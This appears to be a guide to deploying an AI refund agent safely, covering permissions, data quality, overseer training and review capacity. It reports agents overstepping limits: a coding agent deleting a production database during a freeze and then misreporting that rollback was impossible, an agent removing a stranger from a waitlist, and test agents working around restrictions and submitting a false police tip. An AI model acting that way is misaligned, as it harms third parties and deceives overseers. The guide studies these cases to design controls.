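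Most of this is ordinary security practice that would also protect the retailer from a careless employee or a stolen laptop. A retailer that can't list which accounts may issue refunds already has a problem, and an agent would make it worse by acting faster and more often. The agencies likewise advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks.

The guidance rests on expert judgement and constructed scenarios, and it doesn't measure how much each control reduces losses. Its main audience is governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a failure can do far more damage than a mistaken refund. The retailer can reasonably treat the prerequisites as a minimum and be more flexible about which tasks count as low-risk.

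### Three incidents and the missing controls

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the live records. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody was supposed to change anything. Lemkin's posts, which the news site LatestLY reproduced, describe how the agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

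The agent was doing development work, so it did not need write access to live data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving the rollback system and developing a planning-only mode. Tom's Hardware reported that Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". The freeze was only an instruction, whereas a separate database with its own credentials would have stopped the deletion whether or not the agent followed that instruction. If the rollback had been rehearsed, Lemkin also would not have had to rely on the agent to tell him whether the data was gone.

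In a case from August 2026, the missing control was partly in someone else's system. An Australian man had asked his agent to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agent booked further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking service checked whether users had authority to add a booking but not whether the booking they were cancelling was their own, so the agent could remove the other customer but couldn't add them back.

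Accounts differ on how much the user prompted this. The Next Web, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the removal came before he asked for anything of the kind. *AI Genie in the Wild*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes a passage from ABC's report in which his question about moving up the list came first. The order matters for judging the agent and its user, but the same controls would have helped either way. The booking service needed to check ownership on every action, and the user needed an approval step before the agent changed anything that affected other people.

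The retailer could be on either side of such an incident, because its agent may use a carrier's website and customers may send their own agents to its refund page. The retailer should check that customers can open and cancel only their own refund requests.

Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a restriction on data, and getting round the limits of a web tool. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, so the cases show that such behaviour can happen but not how often.

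In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic admitted that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

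A longer list of prohibitions would have covered that form, but probably not the next unforeseen action. Blocking submissions to all but approved sites would have covered both, as would using copied web pages with no connection to the real ones. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

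The police tip also shows the limits of logging. Anthropic had transcripts of its tests, but the police heard about the tip only on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later. The tip did no further harm because the website had marked it as spam. If the retailer kept a complete log but nobody read it for 11 weeks, more than 20,000 refund requests would build up in it. The retailer therefore needs automatic alerts for unusual calls and a named person who responds to them.

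### Do tight permissions cost too much?

Narrow permissions take time to design and maintain, and a common objection is that every restriction makes the agent less flexible and hands work back to a person. The agencies describe a company that gives its procurement agent broad access to reduce this friction. In their scenario, an attacker who takes over one minor tool inherits all that access and can approve payments.

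How much a restriction reduces the agent's usefulness depends on which permission it limits. Suppose 385 of the 400 daily requests are for $200 or less. The cap then sends only 15 requests a day to a person and prevents the largest single losses. Blocking access to the carrier's delivery dates would reduce the agent's usefulness far more, because it would need help applying the 30-day rule to every request. Much of the work in a refund is finding and comparing records, so the retailer can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent read what the procedure requires while strictly limiting payments and changes. Read access still needs limits, since the agent doesn't need a customer's full purchase history to check a refund request for one kettle.

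Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of its cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A restriction could therefore prompt an agent to look for another route, and a partial block might be worse than it seems. This is a reason both to enforce limits in every system the agent can reach and to give it an acceptable way to stop. When the payment service refuses a $240 refund, it should return a message that the case needs the refund lead, and the agent should have a tool for escalating it. After two refusals on the same case, the software can escalate automatically.

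The retailer can measure how much useful work its restrictions block by reviewing the refused calls each week. If 30 calls failed because the agent couldn't open photos stored in an older system, the retailer should probably grant it read access to that folder. If they were attempts to refund orders without an approved case, the restriction is working as intended, and the retailer needs to find out why the agent keeps trying.

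## The quality of the data the agent reads and changes

An agent can follow its procedure, stay within its permissions and still pay the wrong amount because a record is wrong. Suppose someone typed the price of the $38 kettle as $83. In a monthly sales report, the extra $45 would disappear into a large total, and an analyst who noticed it could correct the report. The refund agent reads the same record and proposes a payment of $83. That is well under the $200 cap, and the clerk who approves it sees $83 on the order page too. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

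### Five properties of a usable record

*Data Quality Assessments* (2026) defines data quality as fitness for use, so some requirements depend on the business process. A delivery date recorded two days late is fine for a quarterly review of carriers, but it could make the agent tell a customer that a delivered parcel is still on its way.

Five data properties matter most for an agent that acts. In the table, the definitions of the first four follow *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which draws on an international standard. Their measures come from the textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The fifth definition adapts one in *Enterprise Data Asset Quality* (2026).

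| Property | Meaning | Measure | A failure at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The record matches the real event | Share of records that match a trusted reference | The record says $83, but the customer paid $38 |
| Completeness | Every required value is present | Share of required fields with a value | The order has no delivery date |
| Currency | The record reflects the present state | Time since the last update, against a limit | A parcel delivered last week still shows as in transit |
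| Consistency between systems | Different systems agree | Share of records that agree | The payment service shows a refund that the order database lacks |
| Correct access rights | The agent can read what it needs and nothing else | Needed fields it can't read, and other fields it can | The agent's account can't see refunds that staff issued by phone |

Missing access is easy to overlook. If the agent can't read the refund records, a search for earlier refunds comes back empty, just as it would for a customer who has never had one. Accuracy is the hardest property to measure because the data has to be checked against an outside reference. Two systems that both list a price of $83 may agree only because one copied it from the other.

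When systems disagree, the agent has to know which one to use. *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of office agents, includes a deal that two sales systems record with different amounts. The company relies on only one of these systems, and the agent has to find evidence in the records of which one it is. The retailer can avoid this problem by naming one authoritative system for each field, as its procedure already does for delivery dates.

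### From 98% per field to 38 cases a day

The refund decision depends on five fields: the order number, the price paid, the delivery date, any earlier refund and the seller. If each is correct 98% of the time, and errors occur independently, then

P(at least one wrong field) = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

About 9.6% of cases, or 38 of the 400 a day, therefore contain at least one wrong field. To get this down to 1%, or four cases a day, each field would have to be correct about 99.8% of the time.

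Real errors are often correlated. If a wrong order number leads to someone else's order, the price, date and seller are probably wrong too. If all the errors fell in the same records, only 2% of cases (eight a day) would contain an error. If errors never overlapped, 10% would (40 a day), so assuming that errors are independent gives a count close to the maximum. But overlapping errors are harder to notice, because the details of the wrong order all agree with each other.

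Correlation between errors in different cases is more dangerous. Suppose the delivery date is wrong 2% of the time because the carrier's data feed fails completely on one day in 50. The average is still eight wrong dates a day, but all 400 fall on that one day, and someone who checked the data on any other day would find none.

A wrong field doesn't always cause a wrong payment. A delivery date that is off by one day matters only near the 30-day limit. Besanson (2026), in *SARC-DQ*, gives an upper bound on the share of wrong actions:

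share of wrong actions ≤ ε × ρ × (1 − d × s)

Here ε is the share of cases with a defect, ρ is the highest chance that a defect changes the action, d is the share of defects that a check detects, and s is the share of detected defects that it corrects. With ε at 9.6%, ρ at 25% and no check, the retailer could make up to ten wrong decisions a day. A check that detected 80% of defects and corrected 90% of those would reduce that maximum to about three.

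### How agents handle wrong information

Besanson measured ρ in a stock-ordering task where the best quantity depended on the unit price. Besanson replaced some prices with defective ones, such as prices months out of date, and compared each order with the same agent's order at the true price. Defects that the agent couldn't see in the record itself led to a materially worse order about 60% of the time, and none of the models flagged a problem. The rate was 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 62% for Claude Fable 5, although the models tested differed about fifteenfold in price.

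The agents never saw how old the price was, and nobody can tell that from the number alone. A simple program that could read the date caught every outdated price. It had no rule for unannounced changes of unit, so it caught none of them, and they caused most of the losses. The study covers one task, one company's models and errors that the researcher inserted, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to refunds.

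Agents also overlook dates they can see. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) asked five agent set-ups for India's current population and had the tool return the 2011 census figure, with the year attached. Three reported it as current. Across 40 scenarios with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results, the best set-up passed 29 and the weakest 13. When the tool visibly failed, for example by timing out, the best passed 39 of 40. For the weakest agent, automatic retries fixed the timeouts but barely helped with outdated data, since a second lookup returns the same old record. Some of the models were small or old, and the researchers wrote the data scenarios themselves, so they treat the result as a hypothesis. Empty results had the lowest average pass rate, 4.2 out of 10, so an agent may go wrong when the search for earlier refunds returns nothing.

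An agent may even replace a correct answer with an error from a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by planting plausible errors in their tool results. The models adopted the error in 68.0% of web-search runs, 40.1% of runs with a summary from another model, and 35.5% of runs with a calculation tool. On search questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted the error 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the search errors.

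Only 4.2% of the wrong answers from search and calculation came with a warning. Two Qwen models had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in about nine out of ten calculation runs where they gave the wrong number. Instructing six models to verify conflicting results lowered their adoption rate from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in calculation. So the retailer can't rely on a line in the procedure telling the agent to watch for bad data.

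The refund agent is also at a disadvantage compared with those models because it can't have learned in training what this customer paid for a kettle, so it needs a second source. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an agent's stored records. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when another record or image still supported the right answer. If the retailer gives the refund agent the payment receipt as well as the order record, the agent has some chance of noticing that $83 is wrong.

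### Data without definitions

Even when a value is correct, an agent can misinterpret it. A column called "amount" might hold the price before or after discounts, with or without shipping. Researchers study this problem by asking models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,066 questions from real company workloads. For 96% of them, the answer depended on business knowledge missing from both the question and the database structure. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 6.8% right without documents, 15.9% with a long company document, and 21.4% with only the relevant rules. Human experts, tested on a sample of 212 questions, scored 33.5%, 46.2% and 84.0% in the same three conditions. Even the experts failed most of the time without definitions, and both they and the system did better with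 only the relevant rules than with a long document.

Many of these questions require far longer queries than a refund does. For questions with the shortest queries, the rules raised Claude Code's score only from 27.7% to 33.8%, so the refund agent might gain less from definitions than the averages suggest.

The evidence from retail data is more encouraging. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested three models on 100 questions about a sample retailer. With only the database structure, the models got 45.5% to 50.5% right. With a four-kilobyte document of definitions, about two pages, they got 67.7% to 68.7% right, and the choice of model made no significant difference. Both researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic layers (software that stores such definitions and builds queries from them), but they published their code and data.

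dbt Labs (2026), another vendor, ran 11 questions 20 times each on several models. On the original tables, according to *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), its semantic layer scored 72.7%, against 64.5% for models that wrote their own queries. Rumiantsau and Fokeev report a further result from the same test: when dbt Labs had reorganised the tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 90.0% with its own queries and 98.2% with the layer. Tidier tables therefore seem to account for much of the improvement. The layer also tended to fail by refusing to answer, while self-written queries produced confident wrong numbers. For an agent that makes payments, a refusal is much the better failure.

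*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) instead infers a database's structure from past queries, without any documentation. The retailer could use this method to draft its definitions, but someone would have to check them, since old queries can contain misunderstandings. Half a page is enough to list the meaning, unit, source system and update frequency of five fields.

### When the agent reads its own records

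The refund agent also writes case notes and summaries, and may later treat them as fact. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a customer who returns defective headphones and asks about a refund, but a faulty summary records that they want to keep the headphones and receive a replacement. An agent that reads only the summary may open the wrong kind of case. On the next run, its note on that case will seem to confirm the summary.

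An agent can also record a bad lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes one that tries a prohibited payment method, gets a rejection and stores the advice to reorder the steps and try again. An agent can also damage the records while reporting success. In logs from *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a small model created a new record under a different name but reported that it had updated order 42.

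In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 150 tasks, each with an error in one stored fact that the task depended on, such as whether a shared branch of the code was protected from overwriting. The errors reduced correct outcomes from 80.7% to 38.7% and raised unsafe actions from 0% to 42.7%. Deleting the record reduced unsafe actions to 9.3%, but the agent then lacked information it needed, and only 45.3% of outcomes were correct.

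Human approval stopped all unsafe actions in a related test but left the wrong record in place for the next task. In sequences of four tasks that began with a wrong record, the agent completed 1.0% of the later tasks correctly. When the researchers' software checked the record against current evidence and corrected it, that figure rose to 92.7%. A clerk who rejects an $83 refund should also correct the recorded price, or the agent will propose $83 again.

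Over time, an agent that reads from and adds to the same data can make it more accurate or less. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had models repeatedly answer from a store of notes and add their answers to it, with no deletions. In 220 runs that started with 90% false notes, the store usually ended up either mostly clean or almost entirely false, with only 3.6% of runs ending in between. With frontier models, 85% of runs ended with the store almost entirely false. The same number of checks helped more early than late. Admitting only notes consistent with the existing ones made the results worse, because it protected the false majority.

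This set-up was artificial, and the results changed considerably with a different method of retrieving notes. But the retailer can avoid most of the risk through the system's design. The agent should decide every refund from the original records at the carrier and the payment service, not from its own notes, which should be for people to read. When the agent changes a record, the system should store the old value and who made the change, so that staff can find every later case that relied on the change.

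### An audit of five fields

Before launch, the retailer needs to check only the five fields that the refund decision uses. It can draw four closed cases from each of the last 50 working days and compare those fields with an independent source. That is 1,000 checks, or about 33 hours of work at two minutes each.

Suppose the delivery date is wrong in four of the 200 cases. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5% to 5%. If all four errors fall on the same day, the carrier's feed probably failed, while scattered errors suggest typing mistakes. The auditors should also count the cases with at least one wrong field, which doesn't require assuming independence. If they find 19, they decide those cases again with the correct values. If five decisions change, about a quarter of the faulty cases lead to a wrong decision, which gives the retailer its own estimate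 of ρ.

The second half of the audit tests whether the agent notices errors. *JobBench* (2026) plants similar faults in one of its office tasks, including unit prices that don't match the order total and customers missing from the master list.

| Field | Independent source | Planted inconsistency | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | The customer's receipt | The order belongs to another customer with the same name | Ask the customer |
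| Price paid | The payment provider's statement | Quantity times unit price doesn't equal the total | Escalate |
| Delivery date | The carrier's own record | Delivery comes before dispatch | Escalate |
| Earlier refund | The payment provider's statement | The search returns nothing because the agent's account lacks access | Treat as unknown and escalate |
| Seller | The contract or product listing | Two systems name different sellers | Escalate |

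The retailer can run ten versions of each fault in its test environment, along with the same 50 cases without the fault. The agent passes a faulty case only if it proposes no payment and names the problem. Mentioning the conflict somewhere in its reasoning isn't enough, given what Yang and colleagues found. The clean cases show whether the agent has started rejecting correct data. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to compare results with prior knowledge lowered accuracy on correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

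Even with ten passes out of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as about 26%. For costly faults, the retailer should therefore add a software rule, such as one that blocks any refund where the recorded delivery date is before the dispatch date.

### Can a strong model cope with messy data?

If the retailer waited for clean data, it would never launch an agent, because hardly any organisation has clean data. Refund clerks manage without it. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) had to make public datasets messier to match the dirty, duplicated and inconsistently formatted data observed in real companies.

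Strong models can handle some flawed data. In Besanson's experiment, a model that reviewed the records caught every superseded one, because it could also see the current version, which contradicted it. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated an asset manager with 415 imperfect contact records. When the agent's instructions stated who was eligible for a mailing, it recognised unconfirmed consents and missing classifications, and argued against using them. Yet in ten runs without pressure from a manager, about 10% of the people it emailed had a duplicate record that contradicted their eligibility. The agent had searched correctly on all three eligibility conditions, but finding a matching record doesn't show whether a conflicting one exists.

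A model's ability to handle an error therefore depends largely on whether it can see evidence of that error. Similar results for cheap and expensive Claude models suggest that a more capable model doesn't remove this limit. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) likewise found no strong correlation between general reasoning ability and robustness to noisy conditions.

Claims that most companies' data isn't ready for agents often come from firms that sell ways to fix it. Informatica, for example, promotes its data-quality software by arguing that agents are only as good as the data they use. Besanson cites surveys by Experian, which also sells data-quality services, in which organisations guessed that 17% to 32% of their data was inaccurate. These guesses may be right, but they cover all of a company's data, so they can't show how often this retailer's delivery dates are wrong.

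The audit can show that the data is good enough for some requests but not others. If delivery dates are wrong by a day or two in 6% of cases and the other fields are nearly always right, the retailer can start by giving the agent only requests that arrive within 25 days of the recorded delivery, where such an error can't change the decision. Clerks can handle the rest until the retailer has fixed the data feed.

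## Training the people who work with the agent

Clerks are likely to approve the $83 refund for the $38 kettle unless they know that the agent takes prices from the order page without questioning them. If they do know, they can check the payment receipt. Few would work this out on their own, so the retailer has to teach it before launch. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

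### Five things to know before launch

| Question | What a refund clerk should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| What may the agent do? | Read orders, draft replies and pay approved refunds up to $200. It may not change customer records. |
| How does it usually fail? | It trusts a wrong price, takes an empty search to mean "no earlier refund", and may report a check it never made. |
| How do I stop it? | Cancel a queued refund during the two-hour hold. If several look wrong, suspend the agent's account and call the refund lead. |
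| When do I take over? | When the customer asks for a person, when two systems disagree, or when the agent escalates the case. |
| Who answers for the result? | The clerk for checking the fields on the list, the refund lead for the rules, the product team for the software, and the retailer towards the customer. |

Training should spend the most time on the agent's typical failures, because a clerk who is told only that "AI can make mistakes" won't know which field to check. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends teaching overseers specific failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. It also warns that the reasoning an agent displays may not accurately explain what it did. Clerks should therefore check the receipt even when the agent's explanation sounds convincing.

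*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recounts *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The retailer likewise can't count on blaming its agent, and it shouldn't blame a clerk for an error that the clerk couldn't have detected from the screen.

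### What customers need and what employees need

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Version 1.5 of the framework, from May 2026, distinguishes people who interact with an agent, such as customers, from people who use one in their own work or oversee it.

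For customers, IMDA focuses on transparency. They should learn at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, how it uses their data and which person they can contact. The retailer can fit most of this into two lines above the chat window. IMDA also suggests asking users to double-check what the agent tells them. This is less useful here because customers can't look up the retailer's internal refund procedure and, according to Blanchard and colleagues, disclosure gives organisations only limited protection from liability.

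Employees need the same information plus training, which IMDA divides into three areas. The first is basic knowledge, including how to instruct the agent and when not to use it. The second is oversight, with regular refreshers and a way to report the agent's mistakes. The third is tradecraft, IMDA's term for the skills employees need to do the job without the agent. IMDA also wants overseers to know the subject well enough to judge the agent's actions. The framework draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, but it doesn't measure whether the training works.

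### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

The retailer could put either its best refund clerks or the employees most comfortable with AI in charge of approvals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence for choosing the clerks. The study covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

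A model read each transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could count as an expert by specifying the exact accounting rules for a script and catching the case the script handled incorrectly.

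Sessions counted as verified successes if the person appeared to achieve their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

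These data are observational. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and users from the same broad occupational group, but experts may still have brought clearer or better-prepared tasks. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts, so a user could have looked like a novice just because the session went badly and Claude kept correcting them. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the finished work, and it has a commercial interest in the product.

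Directing a coding agent is also quite different from approving refunds. Still, most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests that the retailer needs competent clerks more than it needs a few exceptional ones.

Expertise also gives only partial protection against bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw an incorrect AI label on a tutoring question got 66% of those questions wrong, compared with 75.5% for participants from an online panel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists. When the suggested category for a mammogram was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

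### Do warnings and courses reduce over-reliance?

The measure that takes the least effort is an on-screen warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned 186 medical students to see that warning or no warning. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnoses. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The confidence interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction, and these students were already reluctant to take the advice.

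A short lesson on AI can lead users to reject more correct answers without clearly reducing how many wrong ones they accept. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian high school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. They accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (d = −0.25, where d measures a difference in standard deviations). But they rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, against 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference (d = 0.78).

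A simple way to combine the two results is

discrimination = share of wrong advice rejected − share of correct advice rejected

The control group scored 25 points (44.1 − 19.1) and the trained group 14.5 (51.3 − 36.8). The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of everything without making them better at spotting errors, although 36 students are too few to be sure. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One text told people about a specific weakness, that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data.

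Even long training doesn't guarantee that users will resist bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half of them received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received error-free advice (an adjusted difference of 14 points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after the course, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

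A later trial added cues at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 AI-trained physicians, again with errors in the recommendations for three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one worked. At the refund desk, a similar cue could be a red mark beside the price whenever the order page and the receipt don't match.

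Blanchard and colleagues' review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, whereas descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail improved error detection in an experiment across three domains. Experiencing those failures may work better still. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2008 study in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

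Some evidence supports general courses. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 middle school pupils who attended a two-hour workshop judged AI answers more accurately than 40 who did not, and asked follow-up questions more often (59% against 28%). The workshop covered specific problems, including made-up facts and AI's tendency to agree with the user. If the retailer has two hours for training, it should spend perhaps 20 minutes on how agents work and the rest on refunds that its own agent got wrong in testing.

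### Keeping the skill to take over

If the agent breaks down, clerks have to process 400 requests a day without it. Those who have only approved proposals for two years may no longer know where the carrier's website shows the delivery date, and newer colleagues may never have learned. If a third of the clerks leave and are replaced each year, about 70% of the desk will have joined since the launch after three years (1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70). IMDA warns of this loss of skills, because agents tend to take over the entry-level tasks through which new employees learn the job.

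Most of the experimental evidence concerns people who fail to learn a skill, not people who lose one they already had. Trattner describes a randomised experiment in which high school students practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot. They did worse on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a chess study in which students who could ask for AI help whenever they liked did better in training games but worse once the help was gone.

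The evidence is thinner for experienced staff. Trattner cites an observational study that found signs of skill loss in colonoscopy, but other changes could explain such a result. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes a theoretical review suggesting that specific learned skills can erode while basic mental abilities are more resilient. On that view, a clerk would still reason well but might forget the steps of an unusual refund.

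The remedy with the best support is regular practice in which people produce their own answers. Each clerk could decide ten refunds a week without seeing the agent's proposal, then read an explanation of the correct decision. That explanation shouldn't simply be the agent's opinion. In three experiments on judging the nutrients in meals, also cited by Trattner, people learned when they answered first and then read a correct explanation. When they were instead shown the AI's recommendation and explanation after answering, they learned no more than they did from right-or-wrong feedback.

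Trattner also proposes practice questions that people can't answer by copying the AI's verdict. For a refund, the question might be which of four changes would turn an approval into a refusal: a delivery date 31 days ago, a different payment card, a blue kettle instead of a red one, or a different carrier. To pick the delivery date, a clerk has to apply the 30-day rule. Trattner has tested this theory only in simulations, but the questions take little effort to write.

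None of these studies shows how much practice is enough for a refund desk. The retailer can track speed and accuracy on the ten weekly cases and switch the agent off for half a day twice a year to measure the backlog that builds up.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, applies both to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, the organisations that use them in their work. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It originally required both groups to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this to measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) by the think tank Interface. Organisations therefore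 no longer have to guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). They must still take supporting measures, and national market surveillance authorities enforce this duty.

Article 26 is stricter but applies only to high-risk systems, whose deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment moved the start of this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the 2027 date. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the requirement starts on 2 August 2028.

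An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, so a retailer in the EU would have to meet Article 4 but not Article 26. The stricter standard is still worth following, especially on overseers' authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that overseers lack real authority if they work under a throughput target and overriding the system damages their careers. Training cannot fix this if the retailer rewards clerks for refunds per hour, because each rejection then costs them money.

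### A test to pass before approving refunds

Before granting approval rights, the retailer can require a clerk to pass a test of catching the agent's wrong proposals, because attending a course doesn't show that the clerk can do this. The pass marks below are suggested starting points and don't come from research.

| Part | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say what to do in ten short cases, such as a request for $240 | Nine correct, and no mistake about stopping or escalating |
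| Judgement | Decide 40 proposals, 20 of them with planted errors | Reject at least 18 wrong ones and at most 2 correct ones |
| Taking over | Complete five refunds without the agent | All five correct |
| Stopping | Cancel a queued refund and suspend the agent in the test environment | Both within two minutes |

Errors planted in training exercises should copy the agent's real failures, including small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. If the correct price is $38, a planted price of $41 is therefore a harder and more useful test than $380.

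Judgement needs two scores, one for accepting correct advice and one for rejecting wrong advice, because a clerk could catch every error by rejecting everything. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed correct advice more often, not because they got better at rejecting wrong advice.

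Across all error sizes, the experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. If the agent gets 12 of 400 proposals wrong each day, clerks with those rates would stop about five of the wrong ones and hold up 39 correct ones. Clerks at the pass mark would stop about 11 wrong refunds but also hold up 39 correct ones. A colleague should therefore review each rejected proposal before the customer hears anything.

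The examiner should score clerks on what they do rather than what they say they noticed, since Blanchard and colleagues stress that people can doubt an answer and still rely on it. A clerk who writes "price looks high" and then approves the refund should be scored as having missed the error.

Even a good score is imprecise. If a clerk catches 18 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Clerks are also at their most alert during the test, because they know that someone is watching and that many of the proposals are wrong.

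Clerks who fail should review the cases they missed and retake the test with new ones. Everyone should retake the test after a major change to the model, tools or procedure, and otherwise perhaps once a year. The payment service can enforce this by accepting approvals only from accounts with a current pass, so that a manager can't hand the job to an untrained colleague.

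## How many cases people can review properly

A clerk who passes the approval test at nine in the morning may still miss the $83 refund after 80 other cases that day. Careful review takes time and attention, and a refund desk has a limited supply of both. (All the retailer's figures in this section are illustrative.)

Most organisations with agents rely on people's capacity to review cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

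### 26.7 hours of review a day

If a clerk needs four minutes to check a proposed refund against the receipt, the delivery date and earlier refunds, then

review time = 400 × 4 minutes = 1,600 minutes ≈ 26.7 hours a day

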